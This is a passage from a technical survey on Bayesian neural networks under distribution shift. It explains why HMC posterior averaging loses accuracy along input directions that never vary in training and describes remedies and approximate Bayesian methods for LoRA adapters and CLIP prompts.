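HMC's six-point lead over a single network disappears on the corrupted images, while the ensemble and SGLD keep their leads. HMC and the single network score the same on average across the corruptions, but the gap between them varies widely from one corruption to another. On the most heavily pixelated images, HMC scored 44 percent and the single network 69 percent.

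### The comparison with MAP

The single network in that study used a weight decay tuned separately from the HMC prior. In a follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) made a closer comparison. They gave HMC a Gaussian prior with variance 1/100 and trained the MAP baseline with the matching weight decay, $\lambda=1/\sigma^2=100$. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The networks were smaller than before, one fully connected with two hidden layers of 256 units and the other convolutional with five layers. Each HMC average used 90 samples from one chain.

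These are the accuracies of the fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Test images | MAP | HMC average |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 |

Too few samples cannot explain the gap, since 1,200 samples raised the brightness figure only to 23.4 percent.

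HMC's results on new domains were mixed. On photographs of house numbers, the convolutional digit classifier scored almost 20 points lower with HMC than with MAP, while the fully connected network performed similarly with all methods. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another photograph collection, did better with HMC than with MAP, but an ensemble of ten MAP solutions beat both.

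HMC also helped when the training images contained a misleading clue. In one test, ten added pixels identified the digit during training but not afterwards. The convolutional network scored 48.6 percent with MAP, 64.3 with HMC and 73.0 with the ensemble. Lin and colleagues expect averaging to help in this situation.

Calibration suffered less than accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had better log-likelihood and ECE than MAP on average, but under severe corruption its scores on both measures were much worse than the ensemble's. Under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, they were also worse than MAP's.

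### Directions that never vary in training

Izmailov and colleagues traced the failure to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always black, with value zero. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the weight $w$ on an edge pixel never changes the output during training. Writing $\theta'$ for all the other parameters, and assuming that the prior treats $w$ as independent of them,

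$$p(w,\theta'\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')\;p(w).$$

The posterior for $w$ is therefore the same as its prior. The MAP estimate sets $w$ to the prior's most probable value, which is zero, while each posterior sample takes a random value of $w$ from the prior. This difference has no effect on unaltered digits. If noise brightens the edge pixels at test time, the MAP network multiplies them by zero, but each posterior sample multiplies them by random weights and passes the result to the next layer.

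The argument also applies when pixels are linearly related, even if none is always zero. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. In general, if all training inputs satisfy $\sum_i c_ix_i=0$ for some fixed vector $c$, we can rotate the coordinates so that $c$ becomes an axis. A Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction looks the same after the rotation, so the weight along $c$ behaves exactly like the weight on a black pixel. The same holds if the sum is a nonzero constant, because the unit's bias term can absorb it.

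Directions that vary only slightly are almost as loosely constrained. In linear regression with prior variance $\sigma^2$ and label-noise variance $s^2$, $n$ training inputs with variance $v$ along a principal direction leave a posterior variance of about

$$\left(\frac1{\sigma^2}+\frac{nv}{s^2}\right)^{-1}.$$

With $\sigma^2=s^2=1$ and 100 examples, a direction with $v=1$ has a posterior variance of 0.01, but one with $v=0.001$ keeps 91% of its prior variance.

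Two experiments supported this account. The sampled weights had almost exactly the prior's spread along directions in which the training digits hardly varied, while the MAP weights along those directions were close to zero. Adding noise to the test digits only along the 50 least variable directions worsened the HMC average's performance but not MAP's, whereas noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

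The account also explains which corruptions do the most damage. A convolutional layer processes small patches, so the damage depends on whether a corruption produces patches unlike those in training. Shifting a digit sideways barely changes the patches, and HMC performs well. Random noise makes neighbouring pixels vary independently, which breaks the regularities in the patches.

A small training set can cause a similar problem even without a shift, because 50 images span at most 50 dimensions of MNIST's 784-dimensional input space. With 50 training images, HMC scored 53.4 percent on ordinary test digits and MAP scored 66.4 percent. With 100 images, the scores were 65.4 and 74.3 percent, and with 1,000 the gap disappeared. Prompt learning often uses only a few images per class, so this result may be relevant there.

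### From lower confidence to wrong answers

Random weights do not always change the predicted class. Suppose a two-class model gives the right class a logit (its score before the sigmoid) of $2+3w$ on an unfamiliar input, where $w$ has a standard normal prior and does not affect predictions on the training data. The MAP estimate is $w=0$, which gives the right class a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. A single posterior sample predicts the wrong class when $w<-2/3$, which happens about 25 percent of the time. Averaging the probabilities over $w$ gives the right class about 0.72.

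As in the earlier two-class case, exact averaging has lowered the confidence but kept the right answer. Over many inputs like this one, the lower confidence gives the average a better NLL than MAP if the MAP answer is right less than about 81 percent of the time.

This protection can fail when there is a third class. Suppose the right class scores 2 and the two wrong classes score $6w$ and $-6w$. At $w=0$ the probabilities are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so MAP is right. But most values of $w$ raise one of the wrong classes above 2, and the averaged probabilities are about 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. The averaged prediction is therefore wrong, even though the prior is still symmetric and the scores are still linear in $w$.

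Hidden layers add a further problem. A common type of hidden unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is $3w$, the MAP output is zero, but the average output over the prior is about 1.2, because the negative values no longer cancel the positive ones. The next layer multiplies this output by weights that training has already partly fixed. Over hundreds of hidden units, this can systematically push predictions towards certain classes. This effect is bias in the earlier error decomposition, so drawing more samples does not remove it.

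Izmailov and colleagues also proved that in networks of this type, under conditions that include bounded weights, a large enough value in a previously dead pixel makes a posterior sample's predicted class depend only on its weights, not on the rest of the image.

Individual samples can be poor well before that limit. In the earlier HMC study, a single posterior sample scored around 20 percent on digits with strong Gaussian noise, compared with nearly 60 percent for a network trained by SGD. Averaging made up for weak individual samples on clean digits but not on noisy ones.

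### Why cruder approximations can be more robust

Several popular approximations avoid the problem because they stay close to MAP. Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution, so its weights are near zero along directions in which the training data do not vary. The ensemble clearly does not sample from the true posterior in these directions, although Samplawski and colleagues describe such ensembles as doing so in principle. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights from the last steps of SGD, has little spread in these directions because weight decay has already shrunk the weights. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in a network that is still approximately a MAP solution.

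Mean-field variational inference avoids much of the problem for a different reason. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with independent weights. If the true posterior for two weights has variance 0.01 along $(1,1)$ and variance 1 along $(1,-1)$, the best independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance of about 0.02. Its variance along $(1,-1)$ is then also about 0.02, fifty times too small. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, this method scored 62.5 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for HMC. A dead pixel affects only one weight, so in that case the independent Gaussian can reproduce the full prior spread and the resulting harm. A Gaussian with unrestricted covariance would have the problem in every direction.

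A more faithful approximation to the posterior can therefore generalise worse. In the CIFAR-10 study, Izmailov and colleagues measured the average total variation distance between each method's predicted probabilities and HMC's. On corrupted images, a variant of SGLD with momentum and a cyclical learning rate was closer to HMC than plain SGLD was (0.194 against 0.214) but less accurate (76.4 percent against 78.8). The pattern is much less clear across all methods, because the single SGD network was furthest from HMC, at 0.334, and among the least accurate. Any method that closely matches HMC's predictions will also reproduce its mistakes, whatever causes them, so this comparison does not test the proposed mechanism separately.

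This harm can occur even when HMC computes the posterior correctly. Averaging over the posterior minimises expected log loss if the prior describes the world correctly, but under the Gaussian prior a pixel that was always black is as likely to matter as any other, and the data cannot correct this. One partial remedy is a "cold" posterior, which raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, $T$ changes the spread of the parameters. As $T$ falls, the samples move towards MAP. In the follow-up study, $T=0.01$ improved results on noise but worsened them on the brightness and stripe corruptions, with no significant improvement on average.

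### Priors fitted to the inputs

The follow-up's main remedy changes the prior. For centred training inputs with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the EmpCov prior on the first-layer weights is

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\;a\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

where $a$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $v$, the prior variance is $av+\varepsilon$, so weights in unvarying directions stay close to zero in every sample. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

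EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, especially on noise and new domains. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 percent but improved it little under brightness and fog, which change the average pixel value. Adding a constant $k$ to every pixel changes a convolutional filter's output by $k$ times the sum of its weights, so Izmailov and colleagues tried a second prior that keeps this sum small. This prior greatly improved results on brightness and fog, but not on Gaussian noise.

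The need for a second prior suggests that such remedies depend on knowing what kind of shift to expect. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which encode no such knowledge, failed to match MAP across all the corruptions. Input variance is also an imperfect guide to which features matter. If someone photographs digits against patterned wallpaper, the wallpaper may vary more than the digits, and EmpCov would allow larger weights for it. In the test with ten misleading pixels, EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8 to 87.0 percent.

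EmpCov also removes some of the diversity that motivated averaging. In the model of shape and background, it would shrink the prior variance along $(1,-1)$ almost to zero, so every posterior sample would be close to $(0.5,0.5)$. The samples would then give nearly the same predictions for images with conflicting features, and averaging them would no longer be a hedge.

### Does the problem carry over to LoRA and prompts?

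The algebra carries over to LoRA quite directly. A LoRA layer with input $x$ outputs $W_0x+BAx$. If no training input has a component along some unit vector $u$, the training loss does not depend on $Au$, but a test input $x+ku$ adds $kBAu$ to the correction. With independent Gaussian priors on the entries of $A$, $Au$ keeps its full prior spread in the posterior, whereas a true MAP estimate sets $Au$ to zero.

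Common LoRA baselines may lack this protection. LoRA training usually starts $A$ at random values, and plain gradient descent never changes $Au$, because every update to $A$ is built from training inputs. Only weight decay shrinks $Au$ towards zero, and the decay in Bayesian Adaptation Gym is too weak to have much effect. In the digit experiments, SGD without weight decay remained fairly robust because the initial weights were small, and larger initial weights made it worse on most corruptions. An experiment that compares posterior samples with a weakly regularised adapter could miss the harm, because both might contain random values of $Au$.

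Fine-tuning may also produce a smaller effect than training from scratch, because the pretrained output $W_0x$ remains in place and a rank-8 disturbance can affect only eight directions in a layer's output. A narrow prior keeps the disturbance small. A large text dataset also gives each layer many different inputs, so few input directions will be exactly constant, though many may vary very little. How far real shifts push a pretrained model's internal features along these low-variance directions is an empirical question.

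The argument is less direct for prompts, because a prompt changes the vectors that represent the classes rather than multiplying the image's features. Some changes to the prompt might barely affect predictions for the training classes but move the vector of a new class considerably. The posterior would keep much of its prior spread along such changes, while MAP would stay near the centre of the prior, which could be an ordinary phrase such as "a photo of a". Whether that spread harms accuracy depends on how the frozen text encoder responds to the changes.

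No study appears to have tested the mechanism directly for LoRA by comparing HMC with a well-regularised MAP adapter on shifted data. Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark does not include HMC. The closest work is *Robust Langevin Sampling* (2026), which samples LoRA posteriors with noisy gradient steps and reports accuracy equal to or better than leading baselines. Its convergence guarantee uses a measure called Fisher information, which can be small even when the sampler gives well-separated regions of the posterior the wrong weights. *Bayesian-LoRA*, another approximate method, had the best accuracy on five of six shifted question sets. These results suggest that Bayesian adapters do not generally fail, but they cannot show what an accurate posterior would do, because approximation error may itself protect against the problem.

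### Priors for uncertainty in fine-tuned models

Another response is to choose a prior that discourages confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed such a prior in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. It gives high probability to parameter settings whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data.

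A medical application spells out the procedure. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, predicted deaths in hospital from patient records and chest X-rays. They first assembled a "context set" of inputs on which the model ought to be unsure. Some were training examples that they had corrupted, for instance by adding noise to the records or blurring the X-rays. Others were unaltered pairs in which the record and the X-ray had unusually dissimilar representations. They then fitted an approximate posterior $q$ by maximising

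$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathbb E_q[c(\theta)].$$

The first term rewards fit to the training data and the second penalises distance from an ordinary prior $p$. The penalty $c(\theta)$ is high when a parameter setting makes confident predictions on the context set. Because it applies to each setting separately, it penalises confident samples even when they disagree with one another.

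The extra term supplies information about some of the directions that the training data leave free. If the context set includes images with noisy borders, the weights on border pixels affect the objective, so their posterior no longer has to equal the prior. But the objective rewards uncertainty on those images rather than accuracy. For the input with logit $2+3w$, it would favour a probability near 0.5, even though the MAP estimate already gives the correct class a probability of 0.88.

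The reported benefits match this aim. Rudner and colleagues found better calibration, detection of semantic shifts and selective prediction, in which a model can decline to answer when unsure. Lechuga López and colleagues also found substantial gains in selective prediction, but described ordinary predictive performance only as competitive. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) pursued a similar aim. Its prior depends on both the training inputs and the new inputs, and becomes less certain as the new inputs differ more from the training inputs. These methods address confidence under shift, and their gains do not show that averaging restores the accuracy lost in the HMC experiments.

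Pretraining data may offer a more direct way to improve accuracy. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) learned a posterior on the pretraining task and used it as the prior for the new one. Broad pretraining data vary in many directions that a small fine-tuning set does not, so such a prior could constrain weights that the fine-tuning data leave free. Unlike EmpCov, it could do so without forcing those weights towards zero.

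## How are posterior samples of prompts and adapters obtained?

HMC took an extremely large amount of computation even for a 20-layer image network, which rules it out for a large language model. Adapting only a few parameters makes the problem smaller, but a rank-8 LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, still has about six million parameters. Practical methods therefore approximate the posterior. Some fit a Gaussian to it, some train a small group of adapters while keeping them different from one another, and some add noise to training so that the parameters move among plausible settings. The choice of method matters for shifted data because it limits how the samples can differ.

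### Gaussians learned during training

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member $q$ closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid D)$ over draws from $q$. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta))}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)).$$

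The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound reduces the distance to the posterior by the same amount. Training needs only the bound, which is the first two terms of Lechuga López and colleagues' objective.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to LoRA by giving each entry of $A$ its own Gaussian, with mean $M_{ij}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{ij}$. Each training step draws standard normal noise $E$, sets $A=M+\Omega\circ E$ (multiplying entry by entry), computes the loss and uses its gradient to update $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$. $B$ is trained but not random, because LoRA starts with $B=0$ and noise in both factors would make $BA$ fluctuate so much early on that a reliable gradient would need an impractical number of samples. Making only $A$ random also halves the extra memory. BLoB flips the signs of the noise at random for each example so that the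 examples in a batch do not all receive the same noise.

With a prior of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ on the entries of $A$, the KL term is, up to a constant,

$$\frac1{2\sigma_p^2}\sum_{ij}\bigl(M_{ij}^2+\Omega_{ij}^2\bigr)-\sum_{ij}\log\Omega_{ij}.$$

The part with $M$ is a squared penalty on the means. The part with Ω is smallest when $\Omega_{ij}=\sigma_p$, so an entry that has no effect on the training predictions drifts to the full spread of the prior, as the weights on black pixels did under HMC. How quickly it drifts depends on how Ω is parameterised. Wang and colleagues write Ω as the square of a trainable number, so under plain gradient descent with learning rate $a$, the logarithm raises a small Ω by about $4a$ per step. The more common softplus function would raise it by only $a\Omega$, which is almost nothing when Ω starts near zero.

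The prior's width matters less here than it seems to, because $B$ has no prior. Multiplying $\sigma_p$, $M$ and Ω by ten and dividing $B$ by ten leaves the distribution of $BA$ and both terms of the objective unchanged. At the exact optimum, $\sigma_p$ would therefore not affect the predictions. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that it controls a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, presumably because training starts from fixed scales and ends before reaching the optimum. They also reweight the KL term, so the objective is not quite the evidence lower bound.

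At test time, BLoB draws ten samples of $A$ and runs the whole network once for each. All ten come from one Gaussian, which will usually fit only one mode (a separate peak of the posterior). If the posterior has two distant peaks of equal weight, a Gaussian wide enough to cover both would place much of its mass in the improbable region between them, making the KL divergence large. A Gaussian that matches only one peak has a KL divergence of just $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

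Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid BLoB's extra parameters, which make an adapter about 40 percent larger. Their method, ScalaBL, places a random vector $s$ with only $r$ entries between the two factors:

$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A=W_0+\sum_{k=1}^{r}s_k\,b_ka_k^\top,$$

where $b_k$ is a column of $B$ and $a_k^\top$ a row of $A$. This form comes from the singular value decomposition $A=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,V$. The product $BU$ can represent nothing that a freely trained $B$ cannot, so one matrix replaces both, and $V$ takes over the role of $A$. An older way of sampling in a small subspace would multiply $s$ by a trained projection matrix. For an $A$ with 8 rows and 3,584 columns, that matrix would need 229,376 entries, eight times as many as $A$ itself.

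ScalaBL learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $s$ by maximising the evidence lower bound, with an adjustable weight on the KL term, and trains $A$ and $B$ as usual. This adds about 1,000 parameters to a model with seven billion weights, whereas BLoB adds millions. The smaller addition let Samplawski and colleagues adapt a model with 32 billion weights. Prediction still needs one full forward pass per posterior sample.

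The small subspace lets the samples differ only in the strengths of eight fixed corrections $b_ka_k^\top$, each of which responds to one direction in the layer's input. If one correction responds to an animal's shape and another to the background, the samples can rely on the two features to different degrees, but if a single correction mixes both features, no sample can separate them.

Researchers have fitted Gaussians to CLIP prompts in a similar way. Bendou and colleagues describe VaMP, which generates a text prompt from each image's features and samples it from a learned Gaussian. They point out that most Bayesian prompt methods have this single-mode form.

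### Gaussians around a finished adapter

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, left the training of the adapter unchanged. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, measures how sharply the log posterior bends at the trained setting $\hat\theta$ and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\bigl(\hat\theta,\,(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr).$$

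Here $F$ is the Fisher information, an estimate of the curvature from the training data, and λ is the prior precision. In directions where the training data add no curvature, the posterior variance equals the prior variance, as in the earlier regression example.

For six million parameters, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries, so Laplace-LoRA ignores the curvature between layers and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a LoRA factor, one matrix is $8\times8$, but the other can be $4096\times4096$, as large as the frozen weight matrix. Yang and colleagues therefore store a low-rank approximation of the larger one. They choose λ by maximising an approximation to $p(D)$ on the training data, so the method needs no validation set.

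Treating $A$ and $B$ as two separate layers also discards the cross terms in the curvature. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are both scalars equal to 1, and the loss has curvature $h$ in their product. The exact $F$ has curvature $2h$ along $(1,1)$ and none along $(1,-1)$, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. Treating them separately gives curvature $h$ in both directions. With a weak prior, the separation doubles the estimated variance of the product from $1/h$ to $2/h$. Fitting λ may correct part of the error.

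Prediction with Laplace-LoRA does not involve running several sampled networks. It replaces the network by its linear approximation around $\hat\theta$,

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+J_x(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where $J_x$ contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the adapter. The scores then have a Gaussian distribution centred on those of the trained adapter, and the method draws scores from it, converts them to probabilities and averages. This is the linear two-class case from the theory of averaging, so on a yes-or-no dataset the exact average can lower the model's confidence but never change its answer. Computing $J_x$ requires a backward pass for every test input. In their benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

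A cheaper source of spread is the path that training takes. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied SWAG to adapters. They trained at a constant learning rate, half of the earlier maximum, and recorded the adapter's parameters, generally once per pass through the data. From these records they computed the mean $\bar\theta$, the variance of each parameter (the diagonal matrix $S$), and a matrix $R$ of the last $K$ deviations from the running mean. A sample is

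$$\theta=\bar\theta+\frac1{\sqrt2}\,S^{1/2}z_1+\frac1{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,R\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal vectors. The second term varies each parameter independently, and the third makes parameters vary together as they did during training.

This spread depends on the optimiser as well as the data. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, the weights under plain SGD with learning rate $a$ and gradient noise of variance $g^2$ settle to a variance of about $ag^2/(2h)$. Doubling the learning rate doubles that variance without changing the posterior. A single run also stays near one mode. The extended version, MultiSWAG, repeats the procedure in five separate training runs, which can reach several modes but takes five times as much training. Onal and colleagues drew 15 samples for each prediction.

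### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, reduced the choice of a Gaussian to a single number. Their method, TFB, takes any trained adapter and decomposes $B$ as $U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$. It then rewrites the same correction $BA$ as the product of $B'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A'=V^\top A$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$ to row $i$ of $A'$. Multiplying by $B'$ cancels the $d_i$, so the noise in the full weight matrix is

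$$U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_q/d)\,E=\sigma_q\,UE,$$

which has the same size in all $r$ directions. Equal noise on every row would instead disturb a direction with $d_i=10$ ten times as much as one with $d_i=1$.

A binary search then looks for the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the NLL on a reference dataset by no more than 0.3 percent. The reference dataset can be part of the training set. The search uses 500 examples and at most five rounds, and all layers share the resulting $\sigma_q$. Prediction averages the outputs of ten adapters sampled around the one trained adapter.

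Shi and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference if the NLL is convex in $\sigma_q$ over the relevant range and the prior is wide and centred on the trained adapter. In that case, for every weight on the KL term, some tolerance gives the same $\sigma_q$. But the theorem does not show that a tolerance of 0.3 percent corresponds to the weight that Bayes' rule requires, which is one divided by the number of training examples.

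If the starting NLL is $L_0$ and noise raises it by roughly $\tfrac12c\sigma_q^2$, the search returns $\sigma_q^2=0.006\,L_0/c$. This variance does not depend on the number of training examples, whereas the variance of a posterior falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number. With ten times as much data and the same $L_0$ and $c$, the posterior's standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about three, but $\sigma_q$ would stay the same.

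On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, TFB's search took 1,452 seconds, while training BLoB took 7,251. But TFB needs a trained adapter, and training one took another 6,489 seconds. The total of 7,941 seconds is slightly more than BLoB's, so TFB saves time only for someone who already has an adapter or would otherwise have to tune BLoB over several runs. TFB uses less memory than BLoB because it never computes gradients.

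The table compares the five Gaussian methods for one square layer of width 3,584 at rank 8, where an ordinary adapter has 57,344 parameters.

| Method | Parameters with a Gaussian spread | Extra parameters to train | What sets the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLoB | 28,672 | 28,672 | Evidence lower bound |
| ScalaBL | 8 | 16 | Evidence lower bound |
| Laplace-LoRA | 57,344 | 0 | Curvature after training |
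| SWAG-LoRA | 57,344 | 0 | Movement late in training |
| TFB | 28,672 | 0 | Search for one shared scale |

### Projecting a small random matrix into the adapter

*Bayesian-LoRA* combines a small random core, as in ScalaBL, with randomness in both factors. Each factor has its own random matrix $U$, called an inducing matrix, and two trained projections turn it into a matrix of the right shape. (This $U$ is unrelated to the singular vectors above.) For the factor $A$, drawing a sample takes four steps:

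1. Draw a small matrix $U_0$ from a Gaussian whose entries have trained means and variances.
2. Pass $U_0$ through a normalising flow, the trainable transformation mentioned earlier, to get $U$.
3. Compute $T_rUT_c$, where the projections $T_r$ and $T_c$ come from the trained covariance of the prior.
4. Add Gaussian noise around this matrix, with an overall scale κ that training also adjusts.

The same steps with separate parameters produce $B$, and multiplying the two matrices gives one version of the adapter. Training maximises an evidence lower bound with one KL penalty for the inducing matrices and another for the noise in the fourth step. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as it does for ordinary LoRA, and the method adds about 420,000 parameters.

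The flow lets the distribution of $U$ be skewed or, in principle, have several peaks. However, all the samples pass through the same projections and come from a single training run. The KL divergence again gives only a small penalty for settling on one mode, so a flexible family does not guarantee that the samples cover several modes.

If the distribution of each $U$ shrinks to a point and κ goes to zero, every draw gives the same $A$ and $B$, and the update has exactly the form of ordinary LoRA. The limit describes the form of the model, not a result that training could reach. The penalty for the noise is

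$$\frac n2\bigl(\kappa^2-1-2\log\kappa\bigr)$$

for $n$ random entries, which is zero at $\kappa=1$ and grows without bound as κ approaches zero. Someone who wants the single-setting version has to impose it. Even then, the means have trained under noise and a KL penalty, so they need not match the adapter that ordinary LoRA would have found.

### Particles that repel one another

Several separately trained adapters can cover several modes, but nothing prevents them from ending up in the same one. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains a group of settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, called particles, together. Each step moves every particle according to

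$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\frac an\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla\log p(\theta_j\mid D)+\gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Bigr],$$

where $a$ is the step size and $k$ is a kernel, a measure of similarity such as $\exp(-\lVert\theta_j-\theta_i\rVert^2/h)$. The first term moves the particle towards higher posterior probability, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. For this kernel, the second term is proportional to $(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,k(\theta_j,\theta_i)$, which pushes particle $i$ away from particle $j$. The standard algorithm has $\gamma=1$.

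The SVGD update adds no noise, so the particles differ only because of their starting points, the order of the data and the repulsion. With one particle, there is no repulsion and SVGD reduces to gradient ascent towards a MAP estimate. If the kernel is so narrow that distant particles barely affect one another, each particle does the same, and the result is an ordinary ensemble.

Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, made this affordable by giving every particle the same frozen weights and its own adapter, $W_i=W_0+B_iA_i$. Their kernel compares the products $B_iA_i$ rather than the factors. An adapter and its sign-flipped copy therefore count as identical, whereas a kernel on the factors could treat them as far apart. Computing the distance does not require writing out the products, because, for example,

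$$\lVert BA\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\bigr],$$

and both matrices in brackets are only $r\times r$. For a square layer of width 4,096 at rank 8, this cuts the work by a factor of about 256.

With five particles on CLIP, Bella trains 1.84 million parameters and needs 4.5 gigabytes of memory, while SVGD on full copies of the model trains 567 million and needs 8.35 gigabytes. With a hundred particles, Bella needs only 5.19 gigabytes. Prediction runs the network once per particle. In the CLIP experiments, Doan and colleagues averaged the raw class scores rather than the probabilities.

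Five particles are very few for a posterior over nearly two million parameters, and Doan and colleagues concede that Bella may miss some of the posterior's diversity. They argue that many modes may represent the same function with the network's hidden units in a different order, so missing them would not affect predictions. This argument covers only duplicate modes and leaves open how many different functions five low-rank adapters can find.

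Two other methods let particles interact. APP, a prompt-learning method that Bendou and colleagues describe, uses SVGD to look for several modes among CLIP prompts. Pham, Truong and colleagues proposed IBDR in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (2025). It builds the interaction into the training objective by training several particles jointly to perform well on data distributions close to the training distribution and rewarding diversity among them.

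### Adding noise to training

A sampling chain produces its samples one after another. Let $U(\theta)$ now stand for the negative log posterior, up to a constant. The simplest chain, Langevin dynamics, adds noise to ordinary gradient descent:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla U(\theta)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\epsilon,\qquad\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The gradient moves the parameters towards probable settings, while the noise moves them away. With small steps and a long enough run, the two balance so that the chain visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. SGLD, the low-compute sampler in the CIFAR-10 study, estimates the gradient from a small batch of data.

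Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) adds a velocity $v$, which lets the chain cross the parameter space faster:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+v,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-\eta)v-\alpha\nabla\tilde U(\theta)+\sqrt{2(\eta-\hat\gamma)\alpha}\;\epsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the friction, the fraction of the velocity removed at each step, and $\tilde U$ is the estimate of $U$ from a batch. Using batches already makes the gradient noisy, so the algorithm adds less noise to compensate, using $\hat\gamma$ as an estimate of the gradient noise. Unlike full HMC, it has no accept-or-reject step to correct the remaining errors. With $\eta=1$ and $\hat\gamma=0$, each step discards the previous velocity, and the update is Langevin dynamics again.

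A chain with small steps can stay in one mode for a long time. Cyclical step sizes address this by starting each cycle with large steps and shrinking them along a cosine curve. The large steps move the chain to a new region, and the small ones sample that region.

ReBaPL, Bendou and colleagues' method for CLIP prompts, adds a force that pushes each cycle away from the result of the one before. The force comes from a repulsive potential,

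$$V(\theta,\theta')=\frac1{d(\theta,\theta')^2+\varepsilon},\qquad F=-\nabla_\theta V,$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps $V$ finite. With one sample per cycle, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set the step size α to its maximum. From the second cycle on, load the prompt saved at the end of the previous cycle.
2. Take a batch and compute the gradient of $\tilde U$, as in SGHMC.
3. Compute the force $F$ away from the saved prompt. In the first cycle the force is zero.
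4. Add $v+\xi F$ to the prompt, where ξ sets the strength of the repulsion. (The paper's pseudocode leaves out ξ, but its main equation includes it.)
5. Update the velocity. Add noise only in the last part of the cycle, after a set fraction of the steps.
6. Reduce α and return to step 2. At the end of the cycle, save the prompt and start the next cycle.
7. After the last cycle, average the predictions of all the saved prompts with equal weights.

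The distance $d$ compares the sets of image representations that the two prompts produce on a batch of 32 or 64 images. Bendou and colleagues tried two distances. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity of representations within each set with the average similarity between the sets. The Wasserstein distance pairs each representation in one set with one in the other to minimise the total squared distance between paired representations.

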